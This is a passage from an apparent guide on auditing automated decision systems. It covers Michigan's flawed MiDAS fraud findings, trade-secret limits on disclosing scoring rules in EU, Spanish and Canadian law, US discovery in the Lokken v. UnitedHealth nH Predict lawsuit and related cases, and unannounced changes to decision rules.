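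The agency then re-examined every fraud penalty from that period that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency reached the original finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

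Overall, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%, according to WKAR (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a higher error rate of 93%, but that figure came from an earlier, incomplete check, in which 20,965 of 22,427 findings were not fraud (Michigan Building Trades, 2017). If all of those cases are among the 40,195 in the table, the agency reversed only about 74% of the others. The first batch evidently had a higher error rate than average, which can easily happen when a batch is not chosen at random.

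Michigan also offers a rare chance to compare appealed and unappealed cases. The state auditor found that only 8% of fraud findings survived appeal, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That means about 92% of appealed findings failed, compared with 70% of unappealed ones, which failed later. The appeal figures therefore overstated the failure rate, but the agency could not defend most of the unappealed findings either. Many people had little chance to object, because the auditor also found that the agency had failed to give the accused proper notice in 2014. Only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, went through appeals.

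### Did the investigators help?

The 85% and 44% figures cover only cases that ended in a penalty, so they leave out everyone an investigator cleared. The gap between them therefore isn't evidence that investigators caught about half of the computer's errors, and the figures can't be used to calculate the actual share.

Suppose that 85% of the cases sent to investigators were wrong to begin with, the same share as among the others, and that investigators never cleared a real fraudster. To bring the share of wrong findings down to 44%, they would have had to clear about 62,000 cases and catch 86% of the errors. But if the computer sent them stronger cases, of which only 44% were wrong to begin with, they may have caught no errors at all. A count of the cases that investigators dropped would do much to show which account is closer to the truth.

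It is also unclear how much the investigators did. The August announcement describes cases referred to an investigator "for further review or action". Three months earlier, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) counted about 28,000 cases with "some level of staff involvement", over 5,000 more than the final table. Neither announcement explains the difference.

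The May announcement does explain why the agency reversed findings that involved staff. By then it had rechecked 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, it had spread an employer's quarterly wages evenly over every week. If someone earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter, averaging would make it look as if they had earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks and hidden it. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

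Even a careful investigator who followed the agency's rule on wages would have confirmed such a finding. If the wage-averaging cases had been upheld, the reversal rate in this group would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%. Much of the 44% may therefore reflect a bad rule that staff applied as instructed, and more review of individual cases under the same rule would have done little to reduce it.

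A reversal also doesn't prove that the claimant did nothing wrong. The agency reversed wage-averaging cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. It said that in most of the reversals overall, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. In another 15% of the May reversals, staff reached the claimant and learned something new. It is fair to criticize the original process for missing that information, but not an investigator who judged the file correctly.

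The re-examination still covered people who had not appealed, which appeals could not do. But the agency was checking its own work under political pressure, and it looked only at people it had accused, so the results don't measure fraud that MiDAS missed. An organisation repeating the exercise should also recheck some cases that the software had cleared.

It also came late for the people affected. The agency announced $20.8 million in refunds in 2017. In January 2024, more than eight years after the agency stopped making decisions by computer alone, a court approved a separate $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

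### Figures to request together

An auditor can learn much more by asking for several figures that cover the same months, types of case and software version.

| Request | Use |
|---|---|
| Number of cases the software decided, reviewers saw and reviewers reversed | Gives the override rate, and shows how many cases nobody saw |
| Expert rereading of a random sample of reversals | Separates corrected errors from false overrides |
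| Expert rereading of a random sample of decisions that reviewers left in place | Estimates the errors they missed |
| Appeals, outcomes and the reason for each reversal, counted by person as well as by decision | Separates mistakes on the file from new evidence |
| Targets, bonuses and extra steps that apply when a reviewer disagrees | Helps to explain a low override rate |

The two rereadings matter most because, together with the override rate, they make it possible to estimate all three unknowns. Suppose the software proposes 10,000 denials and reviewers reverse 100. Experts reread all 100 reversals and agree with 90. They also reread 400 of the 9,900 denials left in place and find eight (2%) wrong, which suggests that reviewers missed about 198 errors in total. The software was therefore wrong in about 288 cases, or 2.9%. The reviewers caught 90 of those, a catch rate of about 31%, and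 wrongly reversed about 0.1% of the correct denials.

The catch rate is the least certain of these estimates because it rests on only eight missed errors. The Wilson interval for the 2% runs from about 1.0% to 3.9%, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 19% to 47%. If the experts reread 1,600 denials and again found 2% wrong, the range would narrow to about 24% to 39%.

Public figures are much less detailed than this. California Insider reports that since 2026 a federal rule has required the insurers it covers to publish their denial, appeal and overturn rates every year. The government is also piloting the collection of Medicare Advantage data by plan and type of service, and KFF says the government expects to extend this to all plans in 2027. Patients will then be able to see which treatments an insurer refuses most often, but someone will still have to reread a sample of the uncontested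 denials to find out how many were wrong.

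## Finding out the decision rule when it is claimed as a trade secret

Experts who reread a sample of denials can show that some were wrong, but the files often don't show why. In Michigan, many of the errors came from one rule about averaging wages, which staff applied case after case as instructed. Finding such a fault requires seeing the decision rule, but the company that owns it may refuse to disclose it, claiming it is a trade secret.

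*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, quotes a 2016 EU directive that sets three conditions for a trade secret. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information don't generally know it and can't readily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. Whoever lawfully controls it must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

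An auditor can apply these conditions to each item a company withholds. Everybody in banking knows that lenders look at income and missed payments, so a credit agency can hardly claim those factors are secret. But the directive also covers the "precise configuration and assembly" of known components, so the exact weights may qualify. A supplier that sends its scoring manual to every prospective customer without a confidentiality agreement will struggle to meet the last condition. A public body that applies criteria set out in a statute can't claim the criteria are secret, though it may still want to protect its code.

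When a decision rule is secret, the person who receives a decision may not know what to dispute. Journalists and researchers may also be unable to check whether a public body's software follows the law.

The reviewers at an organisation that uses someone else's system may know no more about how it decides than the people affected. A German lender generally can't tell how SCHUFA calculated a score. In Spain, electricity companies use a government application called BOSCO to check who qualifies for a discount on their bills. According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), a ruling by Spain's Supreme Court, the company enters the applicant's details and BOSCO returns a green or red flag, which the company must follow. BOSCO gives a reason only when it can't complete the check. The judges thought this could be reasonable, because the company doesn't need to see more of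 the applicant's personal data. But an employee who suspects that a red flag is wrong can't check the reasons for it or change the result.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the court papers as CK. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Article 15 of the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that it didn't have to tell her anything more because of a trade secret.

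The agency had told CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. That decision became final, but the agency supplied nothing further. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city refused because it thought the agency had already done enough.

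CK challenged the city's refusal in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data that the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when a score treats everyone aged 25 to 34 alike.

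CK would also need a way to check that this information was true, so the expert wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after her score.

The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check. The information CK received, including her score, showed that she was a very good credit risk. Yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she couldn't pay even €10 a month. If she had used the agency's explanation to contest the refusal, she would have been arguing about a score that apparently didn't cause it.

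### What the EU court decided

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that CK can require the agency to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the agency used. The agency must provide it even if its calculations are complex. It can't simply send her the formula or describe every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

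They also dealt with the conflicting assessments but left the Vienna court to establish whether the conflict was real. If the agency never gave CK the profile it had produced for the phone company, she has a right to see it. The agency must also explain why the result differs from the one it gave her.

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the person's interest in access against the company's interest in secrecy and decides how much the person may see. This takes the decision away from the party that benefits most from secrecy. Complying carries a fairly small risk for the company, since the authority's staff have a duty of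 professional secrecy.

CK still has no sure way to check the explanation herself. The CJEU neither adopted the expert's list nor ruled it out, and it cited regulators' guidelines that say a company does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. She therefore depends on an official or judge to compare the explanation with the calculation. The City of Vienna had accepted an answer that a court had already found inadequate. By the time of the judgment, CK had been entitled to an explanation for more than five years.

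The duty to explain is also clearest for automated decisions under Article 22, so a company that can pass off a nominal reviewer as the real decision-maker may try to avoid explaining its software too.

### Contesting a score and testing it

Suppose a lender scores applicants by averaging four factors, each worth up to 100 points, and refuses anyone who scores below 60. One applicant gets 80 points for income, 70 for age, 62 for existing debts and 20 for having lived at her address for less than a year. Her average is 58, so the lender refuses her.

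Telling her that all four factors had equal weight would be accurate but unhelpful. She would benefit more from knowing that the lender's records show less than a year at her address, and that a full year would have earned her 50 points instead of 20. Her score would then have been 65.5, enough for the loan. If she has actually lived there for three years, she would know which document to send.

She can contest the refusal with that explanation, but she can't use it to tell whether the software works as the lender describes. Suppose a programming mistake makes the software count time at the address twice. It then gives her 50.4, and the lender still refuses her. The explanation still holds, because with 50 points for her address she would have scored 62.4. But the mistake changes the outcome for some other applicants. One with 75, 75, 70 and 30 points should have scored 62.5 and got a loan,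 but the faulty software gives 56 and the lender refuses.

A tester who had the information on the Vienna expert's list could find this fault by recalculating the score, which would come to 58, not the 50.4 on file. Even without the formula, a tester who knew several applicants' points and final scores could work out the weights. Four weights that add up to 100% leave three unknowns, and each applicant provides one equation, so three applicants with different enough points are sufficient. Further applicants show whether the lender applied the same rule to everybody. Real scores tend to have more factors and more complicated formulas, so a tester would need many more applicants. The year of scores that the expert proposed would provide them.

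None of this would show whether the score predicts who repays. A tester would need repayment records for that, and the lender has none for loans it refused.

### BOSCO's source code

Later in 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to disclose source code to a claimant who wanted to check whether a program followed the law. This is compatible with the CJEU's ruling that a formula or algorithm alone is not an adequate explanation, because CK wanted to understand a decision about herself.

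That claimant was Civio, a non-profit organisation that monitors public institutions. It had built an online tool to tell people whether they qualified for the electricity discount, and some users reported that BOSCO had refused them although Civio's tool found them eligible. Civio told the court that it had found errors in BOSCO's treatment of widows. It also said that BOSCO required large families to give a form of consent that the regulations didn't call for.

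Civio used Spain's transparency law, under which anyone can request information from a public body without giving a reason. In February 2019 the country's Transparency Council granted access to BOSCO's technical specification and test results but withheld the source code, mainly on intellectual property grounds. Two courts upheld the refusal, in 2021 and 2024. They also accepted expert evidence that an attacker could study the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach tax and social security records.

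The Tribunal Supremo reversed those decisions on 11 September 2025. It held that neither intellectual property nor security automatically justifies refusal, because the law requires weighing the harm from disclosure against the interest in access.

The judges accepted that the state owned the copyright in BOSCO. But copyright exists largely so that creators can recover their investment, and the government had written this program to perform a public task, not to compete in a market. Conditions such as a duty of confidentiality or a ban on passing the code to others could reduce the remaining risk.

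The National Cryptologic Centre reported that disclosing source code makes any application's security weaknesses more serious. The judges replied that if a risk common to all software justified withholding code, the right of access to it would be meaningless. They noted that outside scrutiny can also expose weaknesses early, and that Spain had itself published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. BOSCO's code contained no applicants' data.

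They also said a description of how BOSCO works was not enough, because nobody could use it to check in detail whether the program's instructions match the regulations. An error in the program would be repeated across many applications, and Spain had no independent authority to supervise such systems.

Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) presents the judgment as requiring transparency for any public algorithm that affects people's rights. The court supports transparency in general but is more cautious about code, which it says citizens may sometimes need to see. The case also concerned state-owned software. A private supplier could argue that it did invest in order to compete, and the transparency law lists economic and commercial interests as a separate ground for refusal. A public body would still have to weigh those interests against the public's, but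 could reach a different result.

Civio was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025. In August 2026, Vink reported in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio was preparing to cite the ruling in requests for other algorithms, including ones used in social security and public employment services.

### Securing access in the purchase contract

A public body can avoid much of this litigation by settling questions of access before it buys a system, while the supplier still wants the sale. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires Canadian federal departments to do this. Before it was amended in June 2025, the directive required departments using proprietary software to obtain and keep every released version. The government also had to retain the right to access and test the system if a specific audit, investigation or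 court case required it, and the right to authorise outside auditors to examine it. This access was subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the amendments as increasing transparency and improving testing, so a buyer copying these terms should start with the current text.

The directive gave the public less than it gave auditors. Departments had to release custom source code that the government owned, with exceptions such as code that processed secret data. They did not have to release code that belonged to a supplier. If a system had at least a moderate impact, the department also had to have at least one qualified expert review it, and had to publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system went into use. It could instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

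These terms were designed for auditors and courts more than for the staff who review cases. A caseworker who doubted a refusal on an ordinary afternoon couldn't invoke a right that existed for specific audits and proceedings, and had to rely on documentation and training. The access terms also referred to software components, although thresholds, routing and instructions can change an outcome just as much. A buyer can close these gaps by asking for more:

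| Contract term | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Delivery of every released version | The buyer can't rerun an old case on the software that decided it |
| Right to run the buyer's own test cases at any time | The buyer sees only the tests that the supplier chose |
| Right to appoint an outside auditor | Nobody with enough expertise examines the system |
| Disclosure of factors, thresholds and routing to reviewers | Reviewers see a score but can't tell what drove it |
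| Right to publish test results | The buyer may know about errors that it can't reveal to the people affected |

The right to run test cases is useful even if the supplier keeps its code secret. A buyer could take 500 past files, change only the postcode in each, and run them again. If 40 outcomes switch, then changing the postcode alone can change the result in 8% of these cases, whether or not the supplier lists it as a factor. The test won't show why the postcode matters, but the buyer can demand an explanation or stop using the system. A licence that forbids such tests is arguably a worse sign than one that withholds the code.

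### Whether the reasons for secrecy apply to an auditor

Companies defend secrecy mainly as a way to protect their investment, stop people from gaming the decision rule, and maintain security. Each is a reason to withhold some information from some people, so an auditor should ask what harm would come from showing a particular item to a particular person.

The argument from investment is strongest for a company like Dun & Bradstreet, which sells its scores. A competitor that obtained the formula could offer a similar product without paying for the research. That is a good reason to keep the formula off a public website, but a poor reason to withhold it from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and doesn't work for a competitor. The argument is weaker still for test results, because nobody can rebuild a scoring system from the fact that it wrongly refuses 8% of applicants.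 A supplier might reply that its error rate is valuable because it is secret, since customers would leave if they knew it, and the directive's definition, read literally, might cover such a figure. The CJEU was therefore right to rule that showing something is a trade secret doesn't end the argument.

A company may also fear that people will game a rule once they know it. If an insurer investigates every claim above €1,000 and fraudsters find out, they will claim €990. This fear is reasonable when people can easily change what they report without changing the underlying facts. Someone who pays off a debt to improve a credit score has changed the facts and isn't cheating. The fear is also much less convincing when a rule depends on age or verified income, and in BOSCO's case the regulations already set out the criteria.

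The risk of gaming doesn't justify withholding the rule from an auditor, who isn't making a claim. It is a reason not to give individuals very detailed explanations, because they can pool what they learn. In the four-factor score example, three applicants who compared their points and results could work out every weight. An authority balancing these interests might therefore let an insurer tell claimants which factors led to an investigation but withhold the exact limits.

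Source code can help an attacker, as the Spanish government's experts said, but an auditor can read it on a computer with no connection to live databases, at the supplier's office if necessary. Every extra copy adds some risk, so a supplier can reasonably ask how the auditor will store one. Security is a weak reason to withhold factors, weights and thresholds, which generally don't help anyone break into a database. A company that withholds them for that reason should have to explain how disclosure would make an attack easier.

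Confidential access for an auditor therefore meets most of these objections, but everyone else then has to trust the auditor. If the supplier chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. A broad confidentiality agreement can also prevent an honest auditor from speaking out. A narrower agreement could protect the code and the formula while letting the auditor publish the test method, the number of cases and the errors found. It should also let the auditor tell people like CK if the explanation they received doesn't match the calculation.

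## Obtaining the evidence in court

In the United States, a patient whose insurer stops paying for her nursing home can sue and use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which a court can order a party to hand over evidence. She can't write access terms into the insurer's software contract, but she can use discovery to get material that an explanation of her score would leave out, such as records of staff bonuses, internal emails and the log of what a reviewer opened. How much of it she gets depends largely on what she has to prove.

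### From request to court order

Discovery starts without a judge. Each side's lawyers send the other requests for documents and data, along with written questions called interrogatories. Later they can question witnesses under oath in depositions. Under the federal rules, the side that receives a request normally has 30 days to answer it or object with reasons.

The evidence must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the request must be proportional to the needs of the case. Judges weigh the likely benefit of the request against the burden, and consider the importance of the issues, the money at stake, and each side's resources and access to the information. In a dispute over automated decisions, the difference in access tends to favour the claimant's request, because the company holds nearly all the evidence. If negotiation fails, the claimant can file a motion to compel, which asks the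 judge to order the company to produce the evidence. The judge can grant, refuse or narrow the request.

These steps took almost ten months in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the lawsuit by patients and their heirs over the nursing-home algorithm nH Predict. The plaintiffs sent their first requests on 16 May 2025. According to *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), UnitedHealth at first produced only the named patients' records. It also asked the court to split discovery into two stages, beginning with whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in those patients' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused in an *Order* (2025) and sent both sides back to negotiate over the documents.

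Much of the negotiation concerned whose files UnitedHealth would search. The company first suggested searching those of one trainer and the doctors who had handled the named patients' cases. By February 2026 it was searching the files of 16 doctors and staff trainers and had 37,749 documents to review, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Such a search could easily miss whoever set the staff's targets, so the choice of files can matter as much as the wording of a request.

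### What a trade-secret claim can achieve

A company can object to a request on trade secrecy grounds, or ask the judge for a protective order, which limits who may see the evidence and how they may use it. In federal civil cases, trade secrecy doesn't automatically justify withholding evidence. The company generally has to show that the information is a trade secret and that disclosure could harm it. The claimant then has to show that the information is relevant and necessary, and the judge weighs that need against the possible harm. Under the federal rules, the judge may excuse the company from revealing the secret or let it do so only in a specified way.

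The company usually hands over the material under restrictions. The *[Proposed] Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) in the Kisting-Leung lawsuit against Cigna covers proprietary business information and health records, and aims to prevent public disclosure and use outside the case. Opponents often agree they need such an order even when they disagree about its terms. In a fraud case about Medicare Advantage, eHealth's *Defendants' Cross Motion for Protective Order* (2026) begins by noting that both sides see good cause for one. Stricter orders may let only lawyers and outside experts read the most sensitive files, or require them to read source code on a computer with no internet connection.

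A protective order can therefore give a claimant's expert the evidence while keeping it from everybody else. In Lokken, UnitedHealth offered to start producing documents once an order was in place. The two sides later filed a *Joint Motion to Continue Sealing* (2026) for documents that accompanied UnitedHealth's opposition brief. This may be enough for the plaintiffs, but another patient with the same complaint may have to seek the evidence all over again.

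### The Lokken order of 9 March 2026

Judge John Tunheim had already dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. The two surviving claims were for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs therefore need evidence of who made the decisions, and don't have to show that nH Predict's forecasts were wrong.

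Elkins went through seven categories of evidence in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026):

| Subject | What UnitedHealth had to produce | What the judge refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Policies and training for nursing-home claims, and all documents discussing or analysing nH Predict | Policies at rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals, and documents on compliance with general medical standards |
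| Development and use of nH Predict | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, and who developed it | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Purchase of naviHealth, which runs nH Predict | Documents on buying it to handle claims for care after a hospital stay, and the projected savings on those claims | General figures on UnitedHealth's value, revenue and profits |
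| Investigations | Government investigations of AI in these claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms or AI tools |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | The same records for all other naviHealth staff |
| AI Review Board | Its documents on nH Predict and its members' names | Nothing |
| People who ended coverage | Names and contact details of staff involved in the cases of 300 patients, and everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | The names of the staff in every case, who number in the thousands |

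UnitedHealth objected to requests for anything from before July 2019, when it started using nH Predict. Elkins allowed requests for policies to go back to January 2017 because a change in practice could be circumstantial evidence of a breach. The plaintiffs cite a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. That rise alone doesn't show that doctors had stopped making the decisions, since the patients or the coverage policies could also have changed. The older documents should help test these explanations.

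UnitedHealth also argued that the request for development documents rested on a "faulty premise" because, it said, nH Predict doesn't decide coverage. Elkins left that question for later in the case because it is the issue in dispute. But because the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, she accepted a statement in the same sworn declaration that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict in rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals. A company can't withhold evidence of nominal review just by insisting that the review was real, but it can narrow the search with a sworn statement that nobody rebuts. Claimants should therefore look early for outside evidence, such as a former employee's account or a letter that names the tool.

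The judge denied the request for the source code because she was not persuaded that the data, rules, code and guidelines were relevant to the contract claims. UnitedHealth had argued that the plaintiffs never explained why they needed them, and that other documents would describe the tool's inputs and use. The plaintiffs had said they wanted to know how nH Predict worked, what its developers hoped to achieve, and whether they meant it to replace doctors' judgment. Design documents and emails can answer most of those questions.

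None of this decided a trade-secret claim. UnitedHealth first objected to the request for the code on grounds of relevance, burden and vague wording, and its later brief argued that the code was irrelevant and the request disproportionate. Some coverage gives a different impression. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* refers to discovery on a "secretive algorithm", and ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* suggests that courts may order disclosure of such tools' "inner workings". UnitedHealth must produce documents explaining how nH Predict works, but not the code. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) is more accurate because it ties the ruling to the insurer's contractual promises. A plaintiff who claimed that nH Predict miscalculated would have a much better argument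 for seeing the code, and UnitedHealth could then raise trade secrecy.

Later rulings that year were procedural. In May the court extended the production deadline (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, 2026). In August UnitedHealth noted that neither side had yet taken a deposition about the facts (UnitedHealth Group, *Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026). On 1 September Elkins let UnitedHealth add a new defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

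### Three cases about secret software

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use in sentencing of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. Eric Loomis's sentencing judge had mentioned his high-risk scores. The developer, Northpointe, treated the weights behind the scores as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that this prevented him from challenging the scores' accuracy.

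The court upheld Loomis's sentence without requiring Northpointe to reveal the weights. It reasoned that he could check his own answers and the public records that went into the score. It also found that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed it without the score. The court allowed judges to keep considering COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required written warnings about the program's limits, including the secrecy of its method.

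Checking the inputs would catch an incorrect criminal record but not a factor given the wrong weight. The court also relied on the sentencing judge's own account of how little the score had mattered. That is weak evidence, because people who follow a machine's suggestion may not realise how much it influenced them. A claimant who says review was nominal should ask for records from when the decision was made rather than rely on the reviewer's recollection.

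The Houston teachers had more success. Their school district used scores from EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS, to judge how much teachers had improved their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. SAS kept the equations and code secret, and the district conceded that teachers couldn't verify their scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let them proceed towards trial on the claim that this denied them due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. He rejected their other constitutional claims.

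He reasoned that if a public body makes important employment decisions with a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to end the policy, without making SAS disclose its secrets. The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify. This remedy protects both the supplier and the teachers, but it doesn't show whether the old scores were right. It also depends on a constitutional right that people have against public bodies but generally not against private insurers or employers.

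*State v. Pickett* (2021) went furthest towards disclosure. Prosecutors in a New Jersey murder case relied on TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Corey Pickett's lawyers wanted its source code to challenge the program's reliability at a hearing on whether to admit the evidence. The developer, Cybergenetics, offered to let them inspect the code on strict terms, including a $1 million penalty if they mishandled it.

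In Pickett's case, a state appeals court ordered disclosure of the code and related development documents under a protective order. It reasoned that independent experts might find faults that the developer's validation studies had missed, as had happened with other forensic software. It told trial judges to consider whether expert evidence supports the request, how specific the request is, and whether a protective order can safeguard the developer's property. The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they may look, because Pickett needed the code to challenge the calculation itself, while the Lokken plaintiffs are challenging who made the decision.

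### Whether criminal courts should recognise the privilege

Many American states have a rule of evidence that lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to reveal it unless the refusal would conceal fraud or cause injustice. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that this privilege should not exist in criminal cases.

Wexler argues that trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from taking a company's work, and a defendant facing prison is rarely a competitor. Courts can already reject irrelevant requests and restrict the use of whatever they order a company to disclose. The trade-secret privilege also makes defendants show why they need information they haven't seen, and developers have an incentive to claim it too often. She also objects in principle to putting a company's property ahead of a person's liberty.

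In principle, the privilege already gives way when a defendant really needs the evidence, but it's hard to prove that code has a fault before reading it. Developers argue that validation studies are better evidence than code because they show how often the program gets the right answer. These studies are valuable, but a program can do well on simple DNA samples and badly on the kind of mixture found at a particular crime scene.

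The most serious objection is that protective orders can fail. An expert might later work for a rival, and a leak could be difficult to trace. Developers who fear this may charge more or stop selling to the police. But even direct competitors routinely exchange source code under protective orders in patent and trade-secret lawsuits, and it would be odd to trust a rival's expert with the code but not a defendant's. Wexler has the better argument on whether to disclose, and the developers' concerns justify careful terms in the protective orders.

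### What to request to prove that review was nominal

Suppose a patient believes that her insurer's doctors only sign what its software proposes. Her lawyer could ask for the following, limited to the relevant type of care and a period that begins before the software's introduction:

| Request | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Plan documents and policies stating who decides | The promise or duty that the insurer may have broken |
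| Log entries for a random sample of denials, with the software's output, the documents opened, and the time of each step | Whether a doctor looked at the evidence before deciding |
| Copies of the reviewer's screen from the period | What the doctor could see, and whether agreeing took fewer steps |
| Monthly cases, reviewer hours and time targets | Whether the doctors had time for a proper review |
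| Every reversal, with the reviewer's reasons | Whether doctors ever changed the outcome, and why |
| Targets, bonuses and discipline linked to the software's output | Whether disagreement had a cost |
| Training materials and instructions, with dates | What managers told staff to do when they disagreed |
| Recommendations, review dates and outcomes for approvals as well as denials | How closely decisions followed the software |
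| Internal audits, complaints and minutes of any AI oversight body | What managers knew about the quality of review |
| Names of reviewers, trainers and managers who set targets | Whom to question under oath |

Several of the Lokken requests sought "all documents and communications" on a subject, and UnitedHealth objected to the word "all". Asking for data "sufficient to show" a particular fact is better for many items, although UnitedHealth called similar wording vague. A request for the logs might read: "For 300 denials chosen at random from 2024, data sufficient to show when the reviewer opened the case, which documents the reviewer opened, and when the reviewer decided."

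It also helps to describe a department by its function as well as its name. According to the plaintiffs, UnitedHealth first said that its "Responsible AI Board" didn't exist, then acknowledged an "Artificial Intelligence Review Board". The plaintiffs also learned from an independent source about two trainers whom UnitedHealth had not named.

If the insurer objects that producing every file would cost too much, the claimant can ask for a random sample. Suppose the logs of 300 random denials show that nobody opened the medical record in 270. The estimated share is 90%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so doctors probably left the record unopened in 17,300 to 18,700 of 20,000 denials. The insurer might reply that the main screen contained everything important, so the claimant should request copies of that screen along with the logs. The claimant's expert should also help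 choose the sample. In Lokken, Elkins set the number of patients at 300 but did not specify how to select them.

Denials can cluster around the date the software predicted even when each doctor decides independently. UnitedHealth says its care coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews, and if doctors review patients on the predicted day, many denials will fall around then. So if 70% of stays end within a day of the predicted date, that does not by itself show that the software decides.

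The claimant therefore needs the records of every review, including those that extended a stay. If staff ended coverage in 95% of reviews on the predicted day, but in only 40% of reviews of similar patients on other days, scheduling alone would not explain the gap well. Differences between the patients might account for some of it, so the logs and the doctors' testimony would still be important.

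Source code would show little about how doctors review the program's decisions. Two insurers could run identical code, with doctors at one reading each file and reversing errors while doctors at the other sign in batches. An expert who understood every line could explain how the program predicted 17 days, but not whether a doctor would have felt free to allow 20. The code may not contain the thresholds, which companies often store in separate settings, and a machine-learning model's behaviour also depends on values learned from data.

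Code could still help if the claimant suspects that the system sends denial letters without waiting for a doctor. An expert might find the instruction that sends them, though a log showing letters dated before the doctor's decision would be simpler proof. If the claimant needs the code, she should ask for the version and settings in use on the day of her denial, because the insurer may have changed both since.

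## Detecting unannounced changes to the decision rule

A silent update is a change that an organisation or its supplier makes to the decision rule without telling reviewers, the people affected or the public. For example, an insurer can change its software between two patients' claims without changing its written policy. The software then applies a different rule to the second claim, and the doctor who reviews both claims may not know it. Even a silent update that corrects a fault can make an auditor's findings out of date, because the catch rate and test results were measured on the old software.

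### What can change under the same policy

| Part of the rule | Example of a silent update | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A supplier retrains its fraud model on last year's cases | The documented list of factors |
| Threshold | A lender raises its minimum score from 60 to 65 | Every applicant's score |
| Input data | A payroll feed starts leaving out overtime | The model and the threshold |
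| Routing | An insurer sends more requests to clinicians | The clinicians' medical guidelines |
| Possible outcomes | An agency removes one of the software's recommendations | The questions that staff answer |
| Instructions to a language model | A manager adds "refuse if a document is missing" | The model and its version number |
| Supplier's model | The supplier puts a new model behind an old name | The buyer's own code and instructions |

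A small change to a setting can affect many people. If a lender moves its threshold by five points and 5% of its 100,000 applicants score between the old threshold and the new one, 5,000 outcomes change. The same move would change only 100 outcomes if 0.1% of applicants scored in that range.

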